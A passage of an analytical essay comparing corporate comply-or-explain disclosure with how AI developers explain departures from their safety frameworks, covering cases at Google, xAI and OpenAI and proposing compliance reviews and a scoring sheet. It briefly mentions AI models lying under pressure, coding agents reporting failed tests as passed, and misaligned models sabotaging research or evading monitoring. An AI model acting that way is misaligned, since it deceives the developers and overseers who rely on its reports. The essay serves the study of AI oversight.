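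Neither of the two cases below included a declaration of this kind. Both accounts come from Gallagher, who gives the companies' replies only briefly and works for the Midas Project, which campaigns on these issues.

### Google and Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google's framework commits it to running new evaluations when an update makes a model materially better. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode that spends more computation on hard problems and more than doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on abstract puzzles.

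The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When the group followed up, the spokesperson added that Google had also run further evaluations, which supported the launch. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results. Gallagher thinks this suggests that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, the public used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor.

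That inference is plausible but unproven. It is based on the timing and size of the improvement, and the two scores are not quite comparable, because extra computation can raise a score even if the underlying model has not changed.

The commitment as Gallagher quotes it, though, is about what an update can do, whichever model it is built on, so a large enough improvement from extra computation would also count. Google's first reply therefore did not answer the question, even if it was true, but its second might have. If Google ran suitable evaluations before 12 February, it may have done everything it promised, since the quoted wording requires evaluations and doesn't mention publishing them. If it ran them afterwards, or ran less thorough ones, the release was an undeclared departure. Gallagher reports no dates or results that would show which happened. Google could have settled this by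 naming the model it tested, the tests and the dates.

### xAI and Grok Code Fast 1

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders. The fuller version, which contained the limit on lying, came out in August, six months after xAI's own deadline. The limit relied on MASK, a test that first asks a model neutral questions to establish what it believes, then puts it under pressure to say something else, and measures how often it contradicts itself.

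Grok Code Fast 1, the coding model xAI released a week later, was well over the 50 per cent limit. xAI said the limit did not cover a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control over a model, the danger the limit is meant to address, is arguably greater when the model acts as an agent.

xAI's argument isn't absurd. MASK is mostly about conversation, and a programmer fixing a bug will seldom press the model to lie about current affairs. But a coding agent can also report that its tests passed when they failed, and a developer that wants to keep control of its agents should worry about exactly that sort of dishonesty. If xAI had meant to exempt coding models, it had an opportunity to write that down seven days before the release.

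xAI's reinterpretation resembles that of the British companies that printed their directors' pension rates and still claimed to comply. OpenAI's later dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex also turned on which models a safeguard covered.

xAI went on to release Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 per cent, just under the limit. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but the comparison only makes sense if it is the rate of lying.) A score that close to the line proves nothing by itself. It is a good reason for someone other than xAI to run the test again.

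### Independent compliance reviews

The FRC could catch false claims by reading companies' annual reports, but the evidence about Deep Think is inside Google. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers invite an outside firm to examine this sort of evidence and judge whether they followed their own frameworks. Assessing the quality of the framework would be a separate exercise, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

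The reviewer first needs a way to check each commitment. It can grade the sentence as written, or the developer, perhaps with a professional services firm, can break the commitment into "controls", specific steps that someone either took or did not. For the promise of twenty working days, the controls might be a log of when the outside team gained access, a record showing that the safeguards it tested match the ones in the released model, and a block on release until the twentieth day. The reviewer then tests a sample of the controls and reports any failures.

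Homewood and colleagues sketch three versions of such a review. The last row of the table is an inference about how they would apply to the hypothetical developer.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in the relevant fields |
| Evidence | High-level documents such as organisation charts and board minutes | Also internal reports, process records and staff interviews | Also day-to-day communications, system logs and tests of the models |
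| Method | Grade the framework as written | A light set of controls | A full set of controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Effect on releases | None | Some wait until the developer complies in a few key areas | Some wait until the developer complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the developer chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |
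| The broken twenty-day promise | The reviewer misses it unless the board discussed it | The reviewer probably finds it in the access records or hears about it from staff | The reviewer finds it and can check which safeguards the team tested |

The minimalist version would add little because it relies on the documents least likely to reveal a problem and lets the developer announce a review without publishing its result. Readers might well assume that the developer had passed. The middle version seems to be the least demanding one that would give outsiders useful information, because it combines evidence of actual conduct with a published result.

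The pairing of firms reflects a shortage of suitable reviewers. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four as experienced in compliance work but weak on frontier AI. They rate evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research the other way round. (METR is also among the authors' employers, so it has some interest in the idea.)

The researchers' evidence that reviews improve behaviour comes from other fields, including research finding that employees perform better when they expect an audit. The effect seems likely to carry over to AI developers, but nobody has tested it on them. The researchers also acknowledge drawbacks. A reviewer wants to keep its client, especially one as valuable as a large developer. Staff may withhold information because they fear retaliation or because their pay depends on the launch. Reviewers may also leak what they see. One study the researchers cite counted 247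 security incidents that third parties caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020.

Vague commitments are another problem that better access doesn't solve. A reviewer with every log at xAI would still have had to decide whether a limit on "models" covered a coding model. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers list the commitments they found too unclear to assess. This list would be worth publishing even if the rest of the report has to stay private, because it would show outsiders which promises a developer could later reinterpret.

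By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews. Neither appears to have published one. METR has published reviews of some of Anthropic's risk reports, but these are not compliance reviews. The UK code at least requires every listed company to make a claim that others can test.

An annual review would also have come too late for anyone using Deep Think in the week after 12 February. Homewood and colleagues mention reviews triggered by events, such as a major release, but a thorough review before every launch would be slow and expensive. It would be cheaper for the developer to publish a signed declaration on release day and for the reviewer to test a sample of those declarations each year. The people signing would know that the reviewer might later ask to see the logs.

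## What UK and European companies write when they must explain

The reasons companies give when they admit a departure vary widely in quality. In its 1998 annual report, the British company BBA admitted that it had no senior independent director, the board member to whom people can take concerns about the chair. It explained that three non-executive directors had joined in the previous 12 months and that the board needed time to settle before choosing one. A year later Reuters admitted the same departure and wrote that it considered the appointment "unnecessary at present".

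A shareholder could check BBA's reason against the list of directors and ask a year later whether the board had settled. The Reuters sentence is boilerplate with no fact to check. An AI developer that cut its outside testing from four weeks to two could write something just as empty, such as "we judged a shorter testing period appropriate for this release".

Researchers have sorted about 3,000 declared departures in the UK and Germany by the reasons companies gave. They found some explanations like BBA's and many like Reuters's.

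### British explanations from 1998 to 2004

Both examples come from *Corporate Governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2005), which studied 245 non-financial companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large companies listed in London. It checked 1,286 of their annual reports, from December 1998 to June 2004, against eight provisions on boards, committees and directors' contracts, and found 1,576 departures. A journal published a version of the paper in 2010.

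In 17 per cent of these, the company gave no explanation at all, which the code does not allow. In roughly six in ten cases, it gave a general explanation. Rentokil Initial, for example, wrote that long contracts for its directors were "in the best interests of the company". Only about two in ten explanations were specific, meaning they contained a verifiable fact about the company's own circumstances.

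The share of companies that gave a specific reason varied a lot between provisions. More than 40 per cent of those without a senior independent director gave one. Some feared that appointing one would divide the board, while others said the board already had strong non-executives. Companies that did not follow the provision on who sits on the pay committee often just asserted that following it would not be in their interest.

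Companies departed from two rules on board composition more often without any explanation than with a good one. At least 95 per cent of companies already followed those rules, so Arcot and colleagues thought the UK would lose little by making them compulsory. Flexibility has some value if companies use it for reasons they can state, but the companies that departed from these two rules mostly had not done so.

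The share of specific explanations rose from 2001, but individual companies did not get better at explaining, even after the collapse of Enron. A typical company repeated the same explanation each year until it switched to full compliance. Companies with poor explanations switched sooner, which raised the share of specific explanations among those that remained.

This effect makes averages misleading. Suppose ten companies depart from a provision and two explain their departures well. If five of the other eight then decide to comply, two of the remaining five explanations are good. The share of good explanations has doubled from 20 to 40 per cent, even though no company has improved its explanation.

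### The same index in 2005 and 2012

*A typology for exploring the quality of explanations for non-compliance* (Shrives and Brennan, 2015) compared FTSE 350 companies' reports for 2004/5 with those for 2011/12. It left out investment trusts but kept other financial companies, and it covered the whole code. Declared departures fell from 537 to 253, and the share of companies declaring at least one fell from 75 to 47 per cent.

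They also sorted explanations by specificity. Their least specific category is wider than the earlier study's because it includes explanations that name the provision without saying exactly why the company departed from it.

| | None or inadequate | General | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcot and colleagues, 1998–2004 | 17% (none at all) | About 60% | About 20% |
| Shrives and Brennan, 2004/5 | 30% | 25% | 44% |
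| Shrives and Brennan, 2011/12 | 27% | 33% | 40% |

The rise from 20 to 44 per cent is unlikely to be a real improvement, since the first study ends about when the second begins. The code had just changed, and the two samples covered different companies and provisions. The two teams may also have used different criteria for a specific explanation. Shrives and Brennan accepted details such as a director's name or years of service as signs of one.

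Other counts vary just as much. According to Shrives and Brennan, Pass sorted 70 explanations from 50 mid-sized companies in 2005 as acceptable or unacceptable, and found that only 11 companies failed. Grant Thornton's *Corporate Governance Review 2012* (2012) reported that 73 per cent of the companies that explained gave "more than a basic explanation", up from 63 per cent a year earlier. At about the same time, Shrives and Brennan classed only 40 per cent of explanations as specific. Comparing years within one study is therefore safer than comparing one study with another.

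In Shrives and Brennan's study, the share of explanations that were specific fell from 44 to 40 per cent, a change small enough to be chance. Among the 100 largest companies the share rose from 39 to 51 per cent, but the rise was not statistically significant. Among the next 250 it fell significantly, from 47 to 35 per cent. Shrives and Brennan suggest that the largest companies try harder because more people are watching them.

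Companies did present their explanations better over time. In 2004/5, 36 per cent of companies with departures described each one next to the provision's number, and by 2011/12, 58 per cent did. The average explanation grew from 74 to 87 words, and more companies put theirs at the start of the governance report. It seems easier to get companies to number, lengthen and move their explanations than to give a real reason. A law that specified where AI developers must publish their explanations, and under what headings, would probably improve the presentation more than the reasons.

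The explanations remained difficult to read. The average one scored about 23 on the Flesch scale in both periods, while standard English scores 60 or more.

Shrives and Brennan also checked for copying by running 32 explanations for having one person as both chair and chief executive through Turnitin, which universities use to catch plagiarism. Most matched the company's own reports, often from other years. Some matched student essays, presumably because the students had quoted them. Where an explanation overlapped with another company's, the shared words generally came from the code.

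The sample is small, but it suggests that companies can produce boilerplate without copying each other. A board can write its own sentence about the best interests of shareholders that any other board could use. A reader could therefore check an AI developer's explanation for boilerplate by replacing the developer's name with a competitor's and seeing whether anything becomes false. This would work better than plagiarism software, which looks for copied text.

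### Reasons in the UK and Germany

Even specific explanations can give quite different kinds of reasons, such as a director's illness or a considered objection to the rule. *Applying 'Comply-or-Explain'* (Seidl, Sanderson and Roberts, 2009) sorted explanations by the type of reason. It used statements that 129 British and 128 German companies published in 2006, which covered 708 departures. The researchers developed their categories from the texts, coding batches independently and then settling their disagreements.

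The table groups their categories. Figures are shares of all the explanations in each country, counting a bare admission as one.

| What the company wrote | UK | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Admits the departure and gives no reason | 15% | 39% |
| Describes what it does instead and gives no reason | 17% | 8% |
| Gives a reason with no content | 9% | 9% |
| Objects to the provision itself | 7% | 19% |
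| Points to its own situation, such as its size, structure or recent listing | 52% | 22% |
| Other or unclear | 1% | 3% |

Seidl and colleagues counted the first and third rows as not properly justified, or almost a quarter of the British explanations and almost half of the German ones. If descriptions without a reason also count as failures, the totals rise to about 41 and 55 per cent. They excluded these descriptions partly because describing an alternative can implicitly justify it. That seems fair for some cases, though a reader still has to guess why the company preferred the alternative.

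German law at the time required companies only to disclose their departures from the German code, which itself recommended that they give reasons. The British listing rules required reasons, which might suggest that this duty made companies give them.

The figures for the largest companies make this less certain. Among the top 30 in each country, about 11 per cent of the German explanations lacked any reason, compared with one of only 18 UK explanations. Most of the national gap came from smaller German companies, where the share was over 40 per cent. Many of these had a dominant private shareholder, often a family, who needed a public explanation less. The German code was also only four years old, while British companies had worked under comply-or-explain since 1992.

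A duty to give reasons probably helps, but it is hard to say how much. It doesn't seem to prevent empty reasons, which made up about 9 per cent in both countries. The German photo company CeWe Color, for example, explained one departure by saying that it wanted to keep its existing practice. An AI developer required by law to explain every departure from its framework could similarly say only that it followed its usual process.

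The British companies described their own situations better, but many of those explanations were about chance circumstances. The largest group, about 24 per cent of the British total, gave temporary reasons particular to the company, such as a director leaving early and unbalancing the board. Another 13 per cent came from companies that had recently joined the stock market. Hardly any company in either country said that its industry needed different rules.

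This matters for AI because accidents are easier to explain than deliberate choices. If an outside testing team withdrew a week before a release, the developer could describe what happened with little embarrassment. The hypothetical developer that chose to cut testing because a competitor was about to launch would find its real reason much harder to publish. The better British explanations are only weak evidence that it would publish that reason.

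Some companies objected to a provision on principle. Several German companies, for example, opposed a recommendation that directors pay part of any claim on the insurance covering their own negligence. They complained, among other things, that the code asked for a "suitable" share without defining it. Seidl and colleagues note that directors also had an obvious personal interest in not paying.

Comply-or-explain exists for companies that a generally sound rule does not fit, so objecting to a rule on principle is a slightly odd use of it. But the code's drafters can learn from such objections that a rule is bad. British companies long refused to follow a rule that kept chairs off the pay committee, and the drafters eventually accepted that chairs could sit on it and changed the code.

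An AI developer that objects to its own rule also decides whether the objection is right. It could still publish the objection and wait for comments before changing the rule. That would give outsiders some of the protection that British shareholders get from having a separate body in charge of the code.

### Evidence from other European countries

A 2009 study of comply-or-explain in EU member states, carried out by the advisory firm RiskMetrics for the European Commission, found that companies did not sufficiently explain more than 60 per cent of their departures. That is close to the wider German total of 55 per cent. However, codes and legal duties differed so much between countries that a single European figure can't show which arrangements worked.

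Research on Dutch companies gives more evidence about why explanations differ in quality. Shrives and Brennan summarise a study by Hooghiemstra (2012), who scored explanations in 331 annual observations of Dutch listed companies from 2005 to 2009. A missing explanation scored 1 point, a generic explanation 2 and a company-specific explanation 4. Companies scored lower if they had weaker boards, fewer financial analysts following them, more dispersed shareholders or more debt.

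The first three of these suggest that companies explain themselves better when someone is in a position to notice. The finding on shareholders seems to conflict with the German evidence, where companies with one dominant owner often gave no reason at all. Perhaps the type of owner matters. A founding family can ask the chief executive directly, while a large outside investor may want the reason in writing. The Dutch study also found only correlations, and a well-run company might attract analysts and write good explanations without either causing the other.

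If the Dutch pattern carries over to AI, the leading developers will probably explain their departures better than smaller developers do, because more journalists and researchers read what they publish. But these readers have less power than a large shareholder and usually can't see the test results behind a decision.

### The FRC's changing verdict

In 2020 and 2021 the FRC criticised companies for treating the code as a box-ticking exercise. In its 2021 review it listed the disclosure of departures among the areas needing improvement, according to the blog Corporate Law and Governance (2021). By the 2023 review companies were more open about departing, but their explanations were often unclear and the FRC found many examples of boilerplate, according to The Accountant's *Strides made in corporate governance reporting but more work needed*.

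The FRC was much more positive in November 2025, when it announced that companies reporting departures were increasingly providing "clear, meaningful and context-specific explanations" (FRC, 2025). In its November 2026 review, it praised some companies for setting out the risks of their approach and how they were reducing them, but said the overall quality was inconsistent and still needed improvement.

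Guidance may have helped in 2025, since companies had had several years to absorb the advice on explanations that the FRC published in February 2021. Scrutiny may have helped too, since the 2024 review paid particular attention to good explanations, as the legal publisher Conventus Law reported. Both were still present in 2026, so they don't easily account for the less favourable verdict that year.

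The sample had also shrunk, from 73 companies declaring a departure in 2022 to 25 in 2025, so five better explanations would have raised the share of good ones by 20 percentage points. The companies were explaining different things, too. Many of the earlier departures concerned directors' pensions, and a company can say little about a pension rate that it has promised to cut. The most common departures in 2025 concerned audit committees and the chair's independence and tenure. An explanation about a particular chair tends to include a name, a date and some history, so it will look more specific even if the company put in no extra effort.

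The companies that had stopped departing from the code might also have been the ones that had given the worst explanations, as they were between 1998 and 2004. The FRC's announcements don't include the share of explanations that were good each year, so we can't use them to check this.

It is also unclear whether the FRC applied the same standard throughout. Its announcements use words such as "many" and "increasingly", and reasonable readers can disagree about how good an explanation is. In 2012 the FRC called one explanation "succinct", but Shrives and Brennan considered it limited and general.

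The FRC also has a stake in whether companies explain themselves well. In *What constitutes an explanation under 'comply or explain'?* (2012), a report on two meetings between companies and investors, the FRC hoped the result would support its case in Brussels for improving the existing system instead of adding prescriptive rules. A regulator that wants to defend flexibility has some reason to notice good explanations, though this doesn't make the FRC's later reviews wrong.

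The change in the sample probably accounts for a good part of the 2025 improvement, though this is a judgement that the published figures can't confirm or rule out. To test it, someone could have the same people score explanations for the same few provisions from each year, with the dates removed.

Guidance also makes the quality of explanations harder to measure. The law firm Foot Anstey's note *Latest guidance from the UK accounting watchdog* advises companies to name each provision, use the FRC's five criteria for a full explanation and add a cross-reference. Companies that follow this advice should produce more useful explanations, but they may also learn to write a sentence for each criterion. A score based on the criteria would then rise faster than the quality of the reasons.

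Similar statistics for AI would be even weaker, because so few developers have admitted departing from their safety policies that an annual percentage of good explanations would mean almost nothing. Researchers would learn more by publishing each explanation in full, alongside the original commitment and whatever outsiders know about the decision.

### Why rising compliance can be a bad sign

A company can improve its compliance or its explanations without improving its governance, though people often treat all three as one improvement. Suppose the retailer that wants its former finance director as chair appoints an independent outsider instead. Its compliance improves and it has nothing left to explain, but its governance may be worse because it may have lost the person who best understood its refinancing. If it appoints the former finance director and explains the choice very well, its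 explanations improve, but shareholders still don't know whether the new chair will challenge the accounts.

British companies have moved towards compliance. In 1998 more than 90 per cent of the companies Arcot and colleagues studied departed from at least one of the eight provisions, but by 2004 only 44 per cent did. In Grant Thornton's *Corporate Governance Review 2014* (2014), 93.5 per cent of FTSE 350 companies complied with all but one or two provisions of the code. In the same report, the FRC warned that the code should not become too much like a rulebook.

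Shrives and Brennan, like Marco Becht, worry that companies are conforming to rules that do not suit them. A former investment manager at Standard Life Investments makes a similar complaint in the Institute of Directors' *From principles to prosperity*, arguing that departing from any of the code's 41 provisions risks angering shareholders and the media, "so why bother?" The writer used to support comply-or-explain but now wants companies to explain how they apply the code's principles instead.

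When the companies that gave poor explanations in the early 2000s gave up and complied, that could also be seen as a success. Many provisions describe good practice for nearly every company, so a board that can't think of a reason to ignore one should probably follow it.

Shrives and Brennan's counts give little sign that companies in the later period mainly abandoned departures they could not justify, which makes the optimistic reading less convincing. Departures with specific explanations fell from 194 to 84, or by 57 per cent, while those with general, inadequate or missing explanations fell from 244 to 124, or by 49 per cent. Some of the well-explained departures were temporary and would have ended anyway, so the figures don't prove that any company gave up a useful arrangement.

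Companies also seldom stopped complying for a lasting reason that they were willing to state. Arcot and colleagues found only one company in the whole sample that stopped complying with a provision and gave a specific explanation other than a temporary problem. If boards had been adjusting their governance as their businesses changed, there should have been more such cases. Either such reasons are rare or boards did not bother to publish them, and neither possibility lends much support to the case for flexibility.

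An AI developer could also do harm by complying. Suppose it discovers a serious flaw in the safeguards of a model already in use and has a corrected version ready, but its framework requires four weeks of outside testing before any release. Unless it can withdraw the model, following the rule may leave the flawed version in use for those four weeks. Releasing the correction early and explaining why could well be safer, but outsiders would discourage this if they punished every departure.

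But this argument is weaker for AI frameworks than for the British code, which has to suit hundreds of different companies. A developer can write an exception for urgent corrections into its own framework from the start. If a developer goes years without a departure, it may be very careful, or it may have written rules that are hard to break, as many American companies did with their ethics codes.

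### Reading texts to judge decisions

All of these researchers worked mainly from published documents, so they can tell whether a company gave a reason, and often whether the reason was specific, but usually not whether it was the real one.

In 2002, GlaxoSmithKline explained at length why it had to give its executives two years' notice, when the code favoured a year or less for executive directors. It said the longer period protected its intellectual property and helped it compete for staff internationally. Arcot and colleagues classed this as a good explanation, using a test that deliberately did not consider whether explanations made business sense. A long notice period can keep a dismissed executive away from competitors, but it can also make dismissal very expensive, which suits the executive. We can't tell from the explanation how much each of these effects influenced the pay committee.

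Other evidence occasionally hints at motives that companies leave out of their explanations. In the German sample, the healthcare company Fresenius declined to publish each executive's pay, arguing that doing so would make it harder to reward individual performance. Seidl and colleagues classed this as an objection on principle. A study by Andres and Theissen, summarised by Shrives and Brennan, found that among 150 listed German companies in 2002 and 2003, those paying their executives more than average were less likely to follow the recommendation to disclose individual pay. This doesn't show why Fresenius declined, but it suggests that some companies had a motive that a principled explanation would not mention.

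A company can also make a good decision and publish a poor explanation of it. Seidl and colleagues point out that a company may explain itself privately to its main shareholders and publish very little. Arcot and colleagues reply that a company with convincing reasons could publish them at almost no extra cost, which is fair unless the reasons are confidential. AI developers will have confidential reasons more often, since a full account of why a developer shortened a test might describe a weakness that attackers could use.

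The studies also leave out companies that hid their departures. Shrives and Brennan excluded every company that claimed full compliance, 143 of the 269 in 2011/12. If companies that hide departures would also have explained them badly, the published shares of good explanations are too high.

Arcot and colleagues came closest to measuring results with share returns, which depend on many things besides how a board makes decisions. The FRC has noticed a similar gap in companies' own reports, complaining in 2026 that they too often described what a board had reviewed, discussed or decided without explaining what changed as a result.

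To judge the decisions, researchers would need to see how companies made them. Seidl and colleagues later interviewed people about compliance and came to suspect that companies look to others of similar size when deciding which rules to follow and how to word their statements. At an AI company, a compliance reviewer with the fullest access that Homewood and colleagues describe could go further and compare the published explanation with the messages and test results behind the release. The reviewer might find that the explanation mentions only technical reasons while the messages are mostly about a competitor's launch date, which coding the public text would not reveal.

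## Judging whether an explanation is good enough

Even someone who has only a developer's published reasons can check whether those reasons include the facts needed to judge the decision. Regulators and researchers have already identified most of those facts for decisions by company boards.

### What a company explanation should contain

The European Commission's *Recommendation on the quality of corporate governance reporting* (2014) is non-binding guidance for listed companies in the EU. When a company departs from part of its code, the Commission wants it to explain how and why it departed and how it made the decision internally. If the departure is temporary, the company should say when it expects to comply. If it took a different measure, it should explain how that measure achieves the aim of the rule or otherwise contributes to good governance. The Commission also asks companies to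 avoid standardised language and to make their explanations easy to find.

In its 2021 guidance, the FRC set out five criteria for explanations. A company should give the background to its departure, a convincing rationale, the risks and what it is doing about them, and a date for returning to compliance. The explanation should also be "understandable and persuasive".

If a chair was not independent on appointment, the FRC also wants the company to explain why a new, independent chair might not be as good. Weak explanations tend to omit this comparison. One company wrote only that its non-executive directors "have determined that [the Chair] continues to lead the Board effectively", which may well be true but doesn't address whether an independent chair could do the same.

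The FRC has since relaxed its guidance. In 2021 it let companies judge how fully to address each criterion but expected them to address all five. In March 2026 the FRC dropped that expectation and called the criteria "a helpful checklist". The FRC (2026) told investors in its announcement that a well-reasoned departure is "not a red flag". The stricter 2021 version seems a better model for AI, because most people whom an AI model might harm have nobody to ask about a missing criterion, whereas shareholders can ask the board.

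Shrives and Brennan took a different approach and looked for qualities that a researcher could measure. They chose seven:

- **Location:** whether readers can find the explanation easily, ideally at the start or end of the governance report.
- **Comprehensiveness:** whether the company gives the provision's number alongside a customised explanation.
- **Originality:** whether the company wrote the explanation itself or copied it.
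- **Length:** ideally 100 to 199 words. In their pilot study, no company managed an adequate explanation in under 30.
- **Complexity:** how hard the text is to read, and how much of it is in the passive voice.
- **Specificity:** whether the reasons concern this particular company.
- **Attestation:** whether the auditor raised a concern.

The passive voice matters because "the Code has not been complied with" hides who decided not to comply. Auditors' attestation turned out to be nearly useless. No auditor raised any issue about compliance in either of the two years studied, and some referred to the wrong number of provisions because they were using wording from an old code.

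| What the explanation should cover | European Commission | FRC | Shrives and Brennan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which rule the company departed from | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons particular to the company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the company decided | Yes | No | Indirectly, through the passive voice |
| How long the departure will last | Yes, if temporary | Yes | No |
| What the company did instead | Yes | Yes | No |
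| Risks and how the company is reducing them | Only as general consequences | Yes | No |
| Clear and easy to find | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The three sources agree that an explanation should name the rule, give specific reasons and be clearly written. Shrives and Brennan's other measures mostly concern presentation, so a company could do well on them without telling readers much about its alternative arrangement.

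### A scoring sheet for AI developers

The sheet below is new but based on these sources. No regulator uses it, and nobody has tested whether developers with higher scores make safer decisions. Each item scores 0, 1 or 2, for a maximum of 18. The first six items adapt the corporate criteria, and the last three are added for AI.

| Item | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure | Leaves the commitment unclear | Identifies the commitment or the shortfall | States what the developer promised and what it did |
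| Reason | None, or one that any developer could give | Some relevant detail | A checkable fact about this case, and why the developer did not simply comply |
| Decision | Does not say who decided | Names the person or body | Also says how they decided, including any objections |
| Duration | Says nothing | Gives a vague end point | Gives a date or event, or says that the departure is indefinite and when the developer will review it |
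| Substitute | None, or only "robust safeguards" | Describes what the developer did instead | Also says how far this serves the purpose of the commitment |
| Clarity | Hard to find and hard to read | Either easy to find or easy to read | Both |
| Outsiders | Does not mention them | Describes a danger | Says who is exposed and how much the departure changes their risk |
| Evidence | None | The developer's own results, or a summary of them | Results that someone outside the company has checked |
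| Timing | After release | On release day | Long enough before release for outsiders to respond |

The item on outsiders is included because the FRC's example of a risk, a board that loses independent directors and faces less challenge, mostly affects the company and its investors, whereas a dangerous model can hurt people with no connection to its developer.

Evidence needs its own item because a developer can describe a substitute safeguard clearly without knowing whether it works. Readers understand roughly what they are getting when a retailer says another director will lead certain board meetings, but when a developer says a filter will block dangerous requests, readers also need to know how many it blocked in testing and preferably who ran the test.

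Companies normally explain their departures in an annual report, often months later. Shareholders can still vote out an unsuitable chair at the next meeting. But a developer that withdraws a model can't take back help the model has already given, so reasons published after release come too late to prevent some kinds of harm.

The sheet doesn't score length, because explanations are easy to pad. It also leaves out the FRC's test of whether the explanation is persuasive, because people who already agree with a decision tend to find the reasons for it persuasive, so the score would partly measure agreement. A high score therefore means only that readers have enough information to judge the decision.

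### Two invented explanations

Take the developer that promised an outside team twenty working days with its finished safeguards and gave it ten. Suppose it published this on page 40 of its safety report on release day:

> Safety is at the heart of everything we do. After careful review, we judged a shorter period of external testing appropriate for this release. We have robust safeguards in place and will keep our processes under review.

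Now suppose it had instead published this at the top of its website on 1 June, two weeks before release:

> On 3 March we promised an outside team twenty working days with our final safeguards before we release any model that crosses our biological-weapons threshold. This time the team will have ten, from 1 to 12 June. We will release on 15 June because a competitor is launching that week and we expect to lose customers if we wait. Our chief executive decided this on 29 May, against the advice of our head of safeguards. The team will finish its other ten days on 26 June. Until then, only 200 business customers will have access, and a filter will block detailed questions about dangerous pathogens. In our own tests it stopped 480 of 500 such questions. If our safeguards have a flaw that the team has not yet found, someone at one of those businesses could use it to get help with a weapon. We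 will give the team the full twenty days before our next release.

| Item | Boilerplate | Specific |
|---|---|---|
| Departure | 1: mentions shorter testing, but not the promise or the number of days | 2: gives both |
| Reason | 0: any developer could write it | 2: the competitor's launch, and the cost of waiting |
| Decision | 0: "we" could be anyone | 2: names the role and reports the objection |
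| Duration | 1: "for this release" | 2: gives dates and a plan for the next release |
| Substitute | 0: "robust safeguards" | 2: limits access and filters questions until the team finishes |
| Clarity | 1: readable, but on page 40 | 2: readable and prominent |
| Outsiders | 0: does not mention them | 1: describes the danger but not its size |
| Evidence | 0: none | 1: the developer's own test |
| Timing | 1: release day | 2: two weeks before release |
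| **Total** | **4** | **16** |

The specific explanation scores 16, but the decision it describes could still be terrible. The developer is accepting some extra risk of a biological attack to keep customers. Its filter caught 96 per cent of the test questions, which may not be reassuring. If each attempt had an independent 4 per cent chance of getting through, someone who tried 17 times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once, though real attempts aren't independent.

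Readers can make this objection only because the developer told them about the competitor, the filter and the overruled head of safeguards. The boilerplate gives critics much less to quote. A developer that expects a candid explanation to cause it more trouble than a vague one will probably write a vague one, unless somebody penalises it for that.

### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first release it treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's main cybersecurity tests. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that the model reached the High level but applied the label as a precaution because it could not rule this out.

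The dispute is about what that label required. In its April 2025 framework, then in force, OpenAI set out its cybersecurity rules in a table with columns for the capability threshold, the associated risks and "safeguard guidelines". For a High model, the guidelines include the instruction "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", which applies to "large-scale internal deployment", meaning heavy use by OpenAI itself. A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research or evading monitoring.

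The guidelines column contains no other condition. But the risks column describes a model that could get past OpenAI's own controls "[i]n conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to complete something like a serious cyberattack.

In a note near the end of the safety report, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Readers might take it to mean that every High cybersecurity model needed the misalignment safeguards before internal use. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex did. It promised to clarify the wording in future versions.

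In the same part of the report, OpenAI admits that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. It also admits that it monitored its staff's use of Codex only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the internal document in which it assesses whether its safeguards are sufficient.

OpenAI's reading has some basis. The framework describes its safeguards as "risk-specific", and the only risk in that row that comes from the model itself is the one tied to long-range autonomy. If the model can't act alone for long, the safeguard has much less to protect against. There is also some evidence that the wording was unclear before anyone had a stake in its meaning. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post about the April 2025 version, listed misalignment safeguards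 as a consequence of High cybersecurity capability but added "probably".

Critics thought the wording was clear. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, quoted Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode as saying of the framework, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Calvin complained that OpenAI had neither admitted breaking its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it first. According to Gallagher, the AI writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler also concluded that the language was unambiguous.

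Another part of the framework supports the critics. OpenAI lists claims it might make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient, and one of them is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". This suggests that OpenAI expected to argue that a model lacks this capability inside a Safeguards Report, with evidence for its Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders who recommend safeguards to senior management, to examine. Under the interpretation in the February note, the requirement never applies to a model that lacks autonomy.

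Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) are even more critical of the document in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. If they are right, OpenAI may have been free to skip this safeguard on any reading of the table, which would defend its compliance but hardly the framework itself.

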